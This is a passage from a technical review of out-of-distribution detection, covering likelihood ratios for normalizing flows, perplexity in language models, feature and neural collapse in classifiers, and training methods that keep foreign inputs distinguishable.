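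Ren, Liu and colleagues, who had divided inputs into a background and a meaningful part, proposed a likelihood ratio in the same 2019 paper. They train a second model p_b on corrupted copies of the training data and use the anomaly score

S(x) = log p_b(x) − log p(x).

The corruption should destroy the meaningful patterns but leave the general background statistics intact. If the patterns and the background are independent and both models learn the background equally well, the background terms cancel.

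Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed file size L(x), in bits:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

This is also a likelihood ratio. A lossless compressor that encodes an image in L bits behaves like a model that gives the image probability 2^(−L), so the compressor replaces the background model. The method assumes that file size measures complexity in roughly the way the flow's likelihood does.

Choi and colleagues used disagreement among separately trained models. Their criterion, WAIC, is

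WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x),

where the mean and variance run over the models, and a low value marks an input as foreign. It assumes that the models agree on normal data and disagree on foreign data. Choi and colleagues reported that house numbers got lower and more scattered values than CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this with five Glows. Their house numbers overlapped with CIFAR-10 or scored higher, and changing the optimiser and the stopping rule to match the original made no difference. They also point out that nobody has given a rigorous argument for why WAIC should measure fit. There is some reason to expect it to fail, since separately trained flows learn similar rules about neighbouring pixels and may well agree about a house number.

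Kamkari and colleagues pair likelihood with local intrinsic dimension (LID), accepting an input only if

log p(x) ≥ τ₁ and LID(x) ≥ τ₂.

One way to estimate LID for a flow is to count the directions in which a small change to the code moves the image by more than a cut-off. Suppose complex images can vary in 100 directions and simple ones in 50, as in the earlier example. Setting τ₂ to 75 then rejects every simple image, however high its density. The rule catches foreign images with a high likelihood only if they can vary in fewer directions than the training data.

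A related method by Osada and colleagues (2024) uses compressed file size in place of dimension. It measures the log-density of each normal image's code and the image's compressed file size. It then fits a mixture of three bell curves to these pairs and flags images with unusual combinations of the two.

Kim reran several of these scores on the same flows, testing each pair of datasets in both directions. The table gives some of the AUROCs for Glow, with the normal data named first. The last two rows are for Kim's own correction, described below.

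| Score | CIFAR-10, house numbers | House numbers, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, faces | Clothes, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 8% | 99% | 51% | 74% |
| Likelihood and file size subtracted | 87% | 53% | 56% | 86% |
| Typicality, single images | 49% | 99% | 43% | 59% |
| Ratio to background model | 85% | 11% | 73% | 96% |
| Mixture of code density and file size | 87% | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| Entropy correction | 98% | 99.9% | 98% | 94% |
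| Similarity alone, without a flow | 99.5% | 99.98% | 99% | 94% |

The ratio raises the first column from 8% to 85% but lowers the second from 99% to 11%. Subtracting file size raises the first column slightly more, to 87%, but lowers the second to little better than guessing. The mixture does well on both, presumably because it doesn't depend on foreign images being simpler or more complex than normal ones. But it separates faces from CIFAR-10 poorly, and those two datasets are similar in complexity.

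### Choosing what "foreign" looks like

Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 that if normal data come from p and foreign data from a known distribution q, the best detector for any given rate of false alarms flags inputs with a high ratio q(x)/p(x). The likelihood ratio above is therefore the ideal detector when foreign data look like samples from the background model, so choosing a background model means assuming what foreign data look like.

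Using likelihood alone also amounts to choosing a q, the uniform distribution, because log q(x) is then constant and the ratio ranks inputs exactly as −log p(x) does. Flagging low likelihood is therefore ideal when every pixel value in the foreign images is drawn uniformly at random. Likelihood detectors do catch such noise almost perfectly.

The standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions gives a way to check how much the choice matters. Let the background model be another normal distribution with the same centre and standard deviation σ. For a point at distance r from the centre, the score is then

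S(x) = constant + (r²/2)(1 − 1/σ²).

The score rises with r if σ is above 1 and falls if σ is below 1. The table compares a wide background with a narrow one. All figures are in nats, relative to a point at the typical radius of √1,000, and a positive figure means the sample is more anomalous than that point. In the last row, every coordinate of a sample becomes +1 or −1 according to its sign.

| Change to a normal sample | Plain likelihood | Ratio, σ = 2 | Ratio, σ = ½ | Typicality |
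|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every coordinate | −375 | −281 | +1,125 | +375 |
| Enlarge every coordinate by a tenth | +105 | +79 | −315 | +105 |
| Keep only the signs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wide background leaves the original ranking unchanged. The narrow one reverses it, so the detector catches the shrunken samples but scores the enlarged ones as more normal than real samples. The typicality test catches both. None of the scores detects the samples in the last row, because all of them depend only on the radius, although these samples are easy to spot from their coordinates, which take just two values.

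The decomposition by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem shows what the ratio gains in return. Applying it to both models, the average score of foreign data Q minus that of normal data P is

[KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(Q‖P_b)] + [KL(P‖P_b) − KL(P‖P_θ)].

The entropies cancel, so the simplicity of the data no longer affects the average ranking by itself. The second bracket is positive as long as the main model P_θ fits normal data better than the background model P_b, which training should ensure. The average ranking can then be wrong only if the background model fits the foreign data much worse than the main model does.

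Whether the ratio works is hard to predict from the data alone. With Glow, it scored 11% on CIFAR-10 images after training on house numbers. When Kim ran the same correction on the same data with ResFlow, another kind of flow, it scored 96%. On clothes after training on digits, it scored 99% with Glow and 9% with ResFlow. So the choice of background model amounts to a guess about foreign data, but the guess depends on details of the network that nobody chose for this purpose and can't be reduced to "more complex" or "less complex".

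The claim also fits most of the other corrections. Subtracting file size uses the compressor as the alternative model of images, the dimension rule assumes that foreign data can vary in fewer ways, and the typicality test assumes that its average likelihood is unusual. WAIC is the exception because it assumes something about how models behave on foreign data rather than about the data.

### Raising the entropy of foreign images

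Kim's correction, which adds more noise to less familiar inputs, gives the flow a noisy version of each input:

x′ = x + noise, with standard deviation (1 − λ)α in each pixel value.

Here λ is the highest cosine similarity between the input's features and those of any stored training image. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The features come from ResNet-152, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The constant α sets the overall strength. The flow needs no retraining.

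The reasoning starts from the entropy formula. If noise with standard deviation σ is added to the foreign images only, the average log-likelihood of normal data exceeds that of the noisy foreign data by at least

(d/2) log( e^(2H[Q]/d) + 2πeσ² ) − H[P] − KL(P‖P_θ),

where d is the number of pixel values. Only σ can be changed, and raising it raises the bound. Kim first tried this with the answers known in advance, adding noise to house numbers and leaving CIFAR-10 images alone. The AUROC was close to 100% once σ passed about 0.01 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

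That is about two and a half steps out of 256, which a viewer would hardly notice. But noise of that size takes about 3.4 bits per pixel value to encode, more than the 2.389 bits per pixel value that the 2018 Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed for images of house numbers. A tiny amount of fine random detail therefore lowers an image's likelihood by more than simplicity raises it.

In real use, nobody knows which inputs are foreign, so the method has to use λ to decide. With ResFlow, the full method raised the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 from 3% to 99%, and for CIFAR-10 images against faces from 58% to 99.99%. It did well on all ten dataset pairs, in both directions.

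However, λ used alone as the detector, without the flow, matched or beat the full method on nine of the ten pairs. Kim doesn't claim otherwise, and also tested whether the flow adds anything when similarity is a weak guide. This test replaced the similarities with random numbers, drawn so that λ alone had an AUROC of about 76%. With house numbers as the normal data, the full method reached 78% to 82%.

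The flow's likelihood therefore improved a poor similarity score. But uncorrected likelihood already scored above 99% on these pairs, so adding the unreliable similarity score made the result much worse.

The method is still weak against some kinds of corruption. On digits with 15 kinds of corruption, it scored 99.99% on fog but 62% on rotation, 70% on both shearing and sideways shifts, and 77% on changes of scale. These four changes barely alter the entropy of an image, and λ helps little with them either. Results also depend on the feature network. For digits against clothes with ResFlow, swapping ResNet-152 for the smaller ResNet-101 lowered the AUROC from 92% to 86%, while the still smaller ResNet-50 raised it to 96%. The corrected method therefore depends on which inputs a pre-trained network represents similarly.

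### Looking at one sound in an utterance

A likelihood covers the whole input, so a small unusual part can have little effect on the total. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes scoring one part while keeping the rest as context. Its test case is a single mispronounced sound in a recording of speech.

A continuous normalizing flow moves noise gradually into data. At each time t between 0 and 1, a network gives a velocity v, and the point x moves along with it. Running the movement backwards from a recording gives its likelihood:

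log p₁(x(1)) = log p₀(x(0)) − ∫ Tr(J) dt.

J is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity v, and its trace Tr(J) measures how fast the flow spreads out around the point. To score one sound, the method finds the path of the whole recording. It then sets the velocity to zero in every dimension outside that sound and adds up only the spreading that remains. The network still uses the surrounding speech to compute the velocity.

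The paper also measures the shape of the path. Training encourages the flow to move in straight lines, so the paths for correct speech should be straighter than those for mistakes. One score averages the cosine between the direction travelled so far and the straight line from start to finish.

The flow was F5-TTS, a speech generator trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings, and the test data were 5,180 utterances by American children aged 6 to 11. Likelihood separated correct sounds from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 64%, or 67% when compared across two conditions, as in a likelihood ratio. The straightness score was close to chance by itself, at 52%, but reached 74% in its relative form. So this correction also depends on having something to compare with. A method based on speech recognition reached 92% on the same task.

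In an example with the word "cat", the mispronounced vowel got a higher likelihood than the correct one, and only pure noise clearly stood out. Likelihood failed to detect the small departure but detected the extreme one, which is the usual order. A model can therefore wrongly assign high likelihood to foreign data without making larger departures harder to detect than small ones.

### Perplexity

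Language models have likelihoods too. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from those before it. Perplexity is the usual summary of how well they do:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens) ),

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. High perplexity seems a natural warning sign for unfamiliar text.

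Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested this with a model that summarises BBC news articles. They measured the perplexity of the summaries it wrote, which reflects the model's confidence in its own output more than how unusual the article was. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 42%, so the model was usually more confident on these than on BBC articles. On articles from a wider range of news publishers, the AUROC was 67%.

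Text further from BBC news was easier to detect. The AUROC was 91% for stories from Reddit, 80% for forum discussions and 85% for chat dialogues, although the scores still overlapped a good deal with those for BBC articles. The chat dialogues were the furthest from BBC news, measured by shared words and phrases, so their lower AUROC than the Reddit stories is a small reversal. The main pattern is still the ordinary one, with perplexity performing worst on the nearest dataset.

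Their English-to-French translation model behaved differently. The table lists the foreign texts from most to least overlap with the training data. Quality is an automatic rating of the model's translations. Normal text had an overlap of 8.3% and a quality of 0.67.

| Foreign text | Overlap with training text | Translation quality | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 7.7% | 0.78 | 39% |
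| News from 2014 | 4.9% | 0.73 | 57% |
| Medicine | 4.3% | 0.64 | 36% |
| Computing | 4.0% | 0.59 | 34% |
| Subtitles | 2.8% | 0.55 | 36% |
| Koran | 2.8% | 0.49 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | 2.5% | 0.57 | 63% |

The low figure for law is harmless, because legal text is close to the training data and the model translates it well. Subtitles and computing texts are much further away than news and the model translates them worse, yet its perplexity is usually lower on them than on normal text. By this measure of distance, detection gets worse between news and subtitles, then improves for Reddit comments. A likely reason is that subtitles and computing texts contain many short stock phrases, which would make them the textual equivalent of simple images, but the paper doesn't test that explanation.

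Ren and colleagues did much better with another likelihood ratio. It compares two bell curves, one fitted to the network's internal activations on training text and the other to its activations on general web text. The AUROC rose to 97% for subtitles and 96% for computing. For law it stayed at 39%, and fell to 27% when the web text came from a different source. As with images, the correction works on foreign data that look more like the background than like the training set.

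### One rare token, many times

The simplest case where perplexity fails is repetitive text. Language models learn to continue patterns, so each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more likely, and models are known to get stuck on a phrase as a result.

Suppose a model assigns a rare token a probability of one in a million at the start of a text. If the token then repeats, the model assigns the second copy a probability of 0.1, the third 0.9 and each later copy 0.99. These probabilities are invented, but the result depends little on their exact values. The negative log-likelihood is −ln(10⁻⁶) = 13.8 nats for the first copy, 2.3 for the second, 0.11 for the third and 0.01 for each later one.

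| Copies | Total cost in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 223 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 26 |
| 6 | 16.3 | 15 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 17.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 26.2 | 1.03 |

If ordinary text has a perplexity of about 20, a string of six copies already looks more normal than real writing. A hundred tokens of ordinary text would have a total negative log-likelihood of about 300 nats, compared with 17 for the repeated token. If departure is measured by the number of repeats, each added copy makes the string harder to detect by high perplexity. A typicality test would catch the longer strings, because their perplexity is too low, but would miss those with five or six copies. Checking for the single most surprising token would catch them all, because the first copy is equally unlikely at any length and only averaging hides it.

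This matters when researchers use perplexity to judge text. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) altered the internal activations of language models to make them mention topics such as coffee, and used perplexity to check whether the text was still good. Text that only repeated "coffee" would mention the topic and could have very low perplexity. They also had a language model rate each text for coherence and compared its ratings with people's, which guards against mistaking such repetition for good text.

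### The base model as background

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of texts, leaves a ready-made background model behind: the base model from before the fine-tuning. The score is

S(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x).

Suppose the base model has an average loss of 3.0 nats per token on the narrower kind of text and the fine-tuned model has a loss of 2.5. Normal text then scores 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5 per token. On a hundred copies of one token, both models have a loss of about 0.17 per token, so the score is about zero and the string now looks more foreign than normal text. The subtraction cancels the effect of repetition, just as it cancels the effect of a plain background in an image.

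The ratio would miss foreign text if fine-tuning raised its likelihood as much as that of normal text. If a model is fine-tuned on polite customer-service replies, the loss on a polite reply about a different subject might also fall by half a nat per token, so the reply would go undetected. The ratio measures whether a text resembles what the model learned from fine-tuning, which may be tone or layout as much as subject.

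The 2022 experiments by Ren and colleagues used models that each did one job on one well-defined kind of text. They are weak evidence about current general-purpose models, for which it is harder to say what text is unlike the training data. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, when they looked for copied passages in the output of commercial chat models. None of the developers disclosed their training data, so the team searched ten terabytes of web text instead. A test of whether perplexity rises with distance from such a model's training data would need a similar substitute, and the measured distance would depend on what the substitute contained.

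## How can very different inputs look familiar inside a network?

Likelihood gave better results on a network's features than on pixels, and feature-distance detectors don't use pixels. These detectors work only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs different features from familiar ones. If it maps both to the same place in feature space, which researchers call feature collapse, no detector that uses only those features can tell the inputs apart.

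van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show it in two dimensions. Their training data are two clusters of points, one for each class, and they follow what happens to a grid of unrelated points around the clusters. A network with no special constraints squeezed the whole plane onto a single line. One unrelated point, which started well away from both clusters, ended up on top of the training data.

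### Why classifiers discard information

A network's layers can lose information about the input but can't add any. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, write this as a chain of entropies, where x is the input and z₀, z₁ and so on are the features at successive layers:

H(x) ≥ H(z₀) ≥ H(z₁) ≥ …

The chain allows a network to lose information but doesn't require it to. The reason it does so in practice is that classification training rewards only what helps to tell the classes apart, and most training methods also penalise large weights. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, work through the simplest case. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is

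x = y·a + s,

where a is the direction that separates the classes and s is everything else. The network computes features z = Ax, and training penalises the size of A. Any part of A that responds to directions other than a adds to the penalty without improving the classification, so the best A ignores those directions. If a foreign input differs from a normal one by a shift δ at right angles to a, its features differ by Aδ = 0, however long δ is.

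The paper assumes only that s is independent of the label, which is not quite enough for the argument. Suppose one measurement is y + n, where n is noise, and a second is n alone. The second is useless for classification by itself, but training would keep it because subtracting it from the first removes the noise. The result holds when the discarded directions are also unrelated to the noise along a.

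Even then, this model doesn't produce a reversal by itself, because the detection rate along a discarded direction stays at the false-alarm rate however large the shift is. A reversal also requires large shifts to lie mainly along discarded directions and small ones along directions the network kept. That is plausible in some settings. A new kind of tumour on a familiar type of microscope slide may change the features that separate known tumours, while a holiday photograph differs from the slides mostly in ways that never mattered for the labels.

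Some training objectives reward collapse more directly. Deep kernel learning attaches a Gaussian process to a network's features. A Gaussian process predicts from an input's similarity to known examples and becomes less certain as the similarity falls. Once the model fits the labels well, van Amersfoort and colleagues show, the part of the objective that training can still reduce is

log |K + σ²I|,

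where K is the table of similarities between training examples, σ² is the noise and the bars denote a determinant. For two examples with similarity k and no noise, the determinant is 1 − k². It is 0.75 when k is 0.5 and about 0.02 when k is 0.99, so pushing features together lowers the penalty. One model of this kind, trained on CIFAR-10, classified 93.6% of new images correctly but had an AUROC of 49.8% on house numbers, which is no better than guessing.

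### Neural collapse

When a classifier keeps training after it gets every training example right, its features tend towards a very regular arrangement, which Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse in 2020. Kim and Yoon (2026) list its four properties in *MahaVar*. The features of each class converge on the class mean, so the variance within classes approaches zero. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two of the C means. The classifier's weights line up with those means. Finally, the classifier comes to assign each input to the class with the nearest mean.

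With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, which is flat however many features the network has. In general C means span only C − 1 directions. A ten-class network with 512 features therefore ends up with almost all its variation in 9 directions and almost none in the other 503. This suggests splitting each feature vector into two parts:

z = Pz + (I − P)z.

P projects onto the directions that separate the classes, so Pz is the class part and (I − P)z is the residual.

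Neural collapse describes the features of the training data, while feature collapse describes where foreign inputs land, and one doesn't have to lead to the other. If every normal input lands almost exactly on one of ten class means, a foreign input has to land on one of them too to pass as normal. Kim and Yoon use this by measuring the variance of an input's squared distances to the class means. Suppose the ten means are all at distance 1 from each other. A fully collapsed normal input has a squared distance of 0 from its own class mean and 1 from the other nine, so the variance is 0.09. A foreign input that lands in the middle has a squared distance of 0.45 from every mean, so the variance is zero. Adding this variance to a Mahalanobis detector improved its results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

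Collapse becomes dangerous when the network also flattens the residuals of foreign inputs and their class parts happen to fall near a class mean.

### Models trained on one kind of image

Yang and colleagues argue that very different inputs are most likely to look familiar when all the training images come from a single domain, such as satellite photographs or slides of colon tissue. The features that distinguish satellite photographs from other pictures are then the same for every class, so the network doesn't need them for classification and can lose them during training. They call this loss Domain-Sensitivity Collapse. In a collection like CIFAR-10, background and style vary with class, so the network keeps more information about them.

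Their main theorem concerns a detector that scores an input by its distance to the nearest training features:

W₁(normal scores, foreign scores) ≤ Lε + 4Lτ².

W₁ is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other. L is a constant no larger than 1, ε measures how much the class parts of normal and foreign inputs differ, and τ² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the residuals. If normal and foreign inputs have similar class parts and all the residuals are short, the two groups get similar scores.

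Similar scores can still be easy to separate. Dividing every feature by 100 would make the bound at least 100 times smaller, but it would not change the ranking of inputs, and so would not change the AUROC. Separation depends on the gap between the groups relative to the spread of normal scores, and neural collapse shrinks that spread too. The theorem also applies only if the foreign residuals are short. In the team's measurements, they were longer on average than the normal ones in 38 of 40 tests, so the networks had weakened the signal without removing it.

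The experiments used eight datasets, with a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier) trained on about two thirds of the classes in each. The remaining classes served as a near shift. For a far shift, the team used images from entirely different domains, including digits, house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays. They measured the extent of collapse by effective rank,

r = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

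where pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction. If k directions share the variance equally, r equals k. The network has 2,048 features, so r could in principle be that high.

The paper uses the reversed form of FPR95, so the last two columns give a Mahalanobis detector's false-alarm rate when it catches 95% of foreign inputs.

| Training images | Classes | Effective rank | False alarms, unseen classes | False alarms, other domains |
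|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 71% | 30% |
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 41% | 13% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 91% | 4% |
| Clothes | 7 | 6.2 | 75% | 6% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 51% | 14% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 77% | 52% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 58% | 14% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 83% | 47% |

The networks do collapse. In six of the eight datasets, the effective rank is close to the number of classes, out of a possible 2,048. But the far shift is easier to detect than the near one on every dataset, so there is no reversal for this detector. Averaged over all eight detectors that the team tried, detection is poor for both kinds of shift but worse for the near one, with false-alarm rates of 26% to 55% for other domains and 70% to 76% for unseen classes.

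Detectors that use the classifier's outputs instead of distances come closest to showing a reversal. The energy score combines the outputs for all classes and flags an input when they are low overall. On satellite images, its false-alarm rate was 50% when detecting other domains and 42% when detecting unseen classes, but the AUROC was about 90% for both. ReAct, a variant that first clips unusually large activations, had an AUROC of 86% for unseen types of colon tissue and 79% for other domains. Both figures varied by 8 to 10 points between tests, so even this gap is uncertain.

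The table also gives little support to the idea that collapse determines how badly detection fails. The kidney tissue network is one of the most collapsed and has the lowest false-alarm rate for other domains, while the rock network is the least collapsed and has nearly the highest rate. The comparison is imperfect because the rock network had only 1,245 training images and classified just 67% of new images correctly.

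Better evidence comes from a network tested before and after classification training. DINOv2 learned from a broad range of images without class labels. Using its original features, a Mahalanobis detector caught 95% of images from other domains with a false-alarm rate of only 1.09%, but catching 95% of images from unseen classes meant a false-alarm rate of 81.21%. After the team trained DINOv2 further to classify each dataset, the rates were about 22% and 68%. As the theory predicts, classification training made the large shift (other domains) much harder to detect and the small one (unseen classes) somewhat easier, but the small shift was still harder to detect than the large one.

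The original DINOv2 features have the opposite weakness. On colon tissue, the AUROC for unseen tissue types was 29%, so the detector usually rated new types as more normal than known ones. Features can distinguish tissue slides from all other pictures without distinguishing one type of tissue from another.

### The Simplicity Paradox

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* that feature-based detectors catch images that differ subtly in meaning from the training data but miss simple images that look nothing like it, such as handwritten digits. They call this the Simplicity Paradox and attribute it to neural collapse.

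Their explanation is that the class part dominates distances in feature space. Suppose normal inputs typically lie at a distance of 1 from their nearest neighbour in the class part, varying by about 0.2, and at a distance of 0.02 in the residual, varying by about 0.005. A foreign input has a typical class part, but its residual distance is 0.06. The full distance is the square root of the sum of the two squares, which is 1.0002 for a typical normal input and 1.0018 for the foreign one. That difference disappears in the ordinary variation of 0.2, even though the foreign input's residual is eight standard deviations from normal. (The numbers are invented, but the team did find that one CIFAR-100 network had 490 times as much variance in its main directions as in the rest.)

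The table gives the paper's results for three types of network trained on CIFAR-100, which show how far the claim holds. It reports FPR95 in its usual form, the share of foreign images that pass as normal.

| Detector | Images | Wide ResNet | DenseNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Digits | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | House numbers | 44.3% | 54.6% | 90.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | Digits | 31.3% | 1.6% | 83.5% |
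| Nearest neighbours | House numbers | 42.1% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| Energy | Digits | 0.01% | 62.9% | 19.1% |
| Energy | House numbers | 87.2% | 87.5% | 81.0% |

Peng and colleagues don't measure the size of these shifts, but it is reasonable to treat white digits on a black background as further from colour photographs of animals and objects than house numbers are, since the house numbers are also colour photographs. On that ordering, the Mahalanobis detector shows a reversal on all three networks, missing nearly every digit. The energy score shows no reversal on any of them, and on the wide ResNet it catches practically all the digits while missing most of the house numbers. The nearest-neighbour detector shows a reversal only on ResNet-18, and even there its AUROC is slightly higher for digits (87.9%) than for house numbers (86.7%). The reversal therefore depends on the detector and can't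 be explained by the networks' features alone.

The paper's main example is the nearest-neighbour detector on the wide ResNet, which passes 31.3% of digits. But the same detector passes a larger share of four of the other six foreign datasets, so digits are among the easier cases for it. The CIFAR-100 tests don't include a near shift such as CIFAR-10, so they can't show that detectors do better on subtle changes in meaning. A separate test with a network trained on ImageNet showed the reverse of the paradox, with the nearest-neighbour detector passing only 11.9% of texture images, which the paper lists among its simple cases, and 62.6% of photographs of plants and animals.

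The proposed mechanism also doesn't explain why the Mahalanobis detector has by far the clearest reversal. It explains how a few high-variance directions could dominate an ordinary distance, but the Mahalanobis formula prevents this by dividing by the variance in every direction.

A better explanation may be that plain images produce weak activations. In many dimensions, shrinking a sample towards the mean can give it a higher likelihood than nearly all the training data. The Mahalanobis detector could miss plain images for the same reason, while the energy score would flag them because their outputs are low. This would account for both rows of the table, and it fits the Mahalanobis AUROC of 43.4% for digits, which is worse than guessing. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on these networks.

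Another pair of results suggests that the low-level look of an image matters. Two of the foreign datasets come from the same collection of scene photographs, but one consists of small crops and the other of whole pictures shrunk to fit. On the wide ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector passed 99.7% of the crops and 38.2% of the shrunken pictures. The energy score did the opposite, passing 16.7% of the crops and 79.9% of the shrunken pictures. Both datasets have the same subject matter, so the difference must come from something about their texture or detail.

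### Measuring the residual separately

If the network has weakened the useful signal but not destroyed it, a detector can try to amplify it. Peng and colleagues compute nearest-neighbour distances separately in the class part and the residual. They standardise each distance using its mean and standard deviation for normal inputs, then average the two. In the example above, the foreign input scores 0 on the class part and 8 on the residual, so its average is 4 and it is easy to detect.

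On the wide ResNet, this reduced the share of digits that passed from 31.3% to 2.3%, and the average over all seven foreign datasets from 36.8% to 26.7%. But on DenseNet, where the ordinary method already worked well, the share of digits rose from 1.6% to 5.5%. On an ImageNet network, the share of images that passed rose from 64.9% to 74.5% for ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of foreign images, and from 11.9% to 15.9% for textures. Giving the residual more weight helps when foreign inputs differ in the residual, but adds noise when they differ mainly in the class part.

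The paper proves that if the average scores of foreign and normal inputs differ by at least some fixed amount Δ, the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged is at most 4σ²/Δ², where σ is the spread of normal scores. As collapse becomes complete, σ goes to zero, and so does this bound. But in the linear model of Yang and colleagues, collapse also sends Δ to zero, which leaves no difference between the average scores to amplify. The remedy therefore depends on how much of the foreign signal survives training, which has to be measured for each network.

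### Training the network to keep more

Other methods change the training so that the network discards less information. Postels and colleagues added a second task, rebuilding the input from the features. This improved detection of foreign data, but close to the training data the scores became less reliable at predicting the model's mistakes. Some of the extra information in the features is irrelevant to the model's accuracy, so an input can look unusual even when the model gets it right.

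Yang and colleagues use DINOv2 as a teacher. For each training image they take DINOv2's features and remove the directions that separate the class means. They then train the classifier to predict what remains, alongside its usual task:

total loss = classification loss + λ · (1 − cosine between predicted and actual remainder).

They discard the teacher after training, so the finished network runs no slower than before. For distance-based detectors on ResNet-50, the paper reports that the false-alarm rate on other domains fell by 11 to 12 points on average. With nearest neighbours, for example, it fell from 35.0% to 22.7%. The gain for the Mahalanobis detector may be overstated. The paper reports that its average fell from 25.6% to 13.9%, but the figures for the eight individual datasets average 22.5% before and 15.6% after, a gain of about 7 points.

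The gains also vary widely between datasets. On yoga poses, the effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47.0, but the Mahalanobis false-alarm rate for other domains barely changed, from 30% to 32%, and classification accuracy fell by 4 points. On clothes, the energy score's false-alarm rate rose from 16% to 54%. Unseen classes remained hard to detect throughout. The method also needs a teacher trained on enough kinds of images to represent the difference, although the far shift here did include chest X-rays, which the team added because they are outside DINOv2's training data.

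### Preserving distances

A third approach forbids collapse directly. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the condition for any two inputs x₁ and x₂:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂).

The distance between two inputs' features must stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs. If the lower multiple, K_L, is 0.5, two inputs that are 10 units apart must have features at least 5 units apart, so their features can't be identical. The upper multiple keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

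The usual way to help keep different inputs apart inside a network is to build it from layers that compute x + g(x) and limit how much g can stretch distances. If g stretches them by a factor of at most c, a layer can't bring two inputs closer than (1 − c) times their original distance. This guarantees separation only when c is below 1. For their CIFAR-10 network, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose a limit of 3, the lowest value that didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. They also point out that the steps that shrink the image break the condition, so the method discourages collapse but doesn't rule it out. Fully reversible networks can satisfy the condition exactly, but they need much more memory and are difficult to train.

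Three well-known methods use these constrained layers. SNGP (2020) and DUE (van Amersfoort and colleagues) both apply a form of Gaussian process to the features. DDU (Mukhoti and colleagues) is simpler and fits a bell curve to the features of each class after training.

The largest improvement was in the deep kernel model, which scored 49.8% on house numbers without constrained layers and 95.9% with them. However, the two versions also used different networks. The unconstrained version used a VGG-19, an older design without the x + g(x) structure, and the constrained version used a wide ResNet. An ordinary wide ResNet with no further constraint reached 93.2% in the same paper, so most of the improvement may come from the change of network.

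The comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues is fairer because it uses the same kind of wide ResNet throughout. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, plain classifier confidence had an AUROC of 94.4% on house numbers and 89.4% on CIFAR-100. SNGP scored 94.0% and 91.1%, and DDU scored 97.9% and 91.3%, which are useful gains of up to 3.5 points. All these methods, with or without constraints, detected house numbers more easily than CIFAR-100, so the larger shift was not harder to detect in these networks. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP was worse than plain confidence at detecting TinyImageNet, with 78.9% against 81.5%.

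SNGP also becomes less uncertain in regions without data as the training set grows. In a one-dimensional test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, its uncertainty in such a region was appropriately high after training on 1,000 examples, but after a million it was as low as on the training data. SNGP uses an approximation with a fixed number of parameters, and enough data leaves little uncertainty about any of them, so the model becomes confident even where there are no examples nearby.

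The constraint also relies on pixel distances, which can be misleading. Two pictures of unrelated things can be close in pixels if both are mostly grey, and preserving that distance doesn't help separate them.

### Does tighter clustering make detection worse?

If collapse hides foreign inputs, forcing the features of each class closer together should make detection worse. Ray (2026) tested this in *Don't Collapse Your Features* by adding a penalty on the distance between each CIFAR-10 image's features and its class mean. The average AUROC over house numbers, unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes and pure noise was 93.7% with the penalty and 94.8% without it. Most of the difference came from house numbers, where the penalty lowered AUROC from 93.7% to 91.6%. The detector caught noise almost perfectly either way.

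This evidence is weak because the comparison uses one training run of each version. Five runs with the penalty ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, a wider spread than the difference between the two versions. The final detector was also trained on examples of house numbers and noise.

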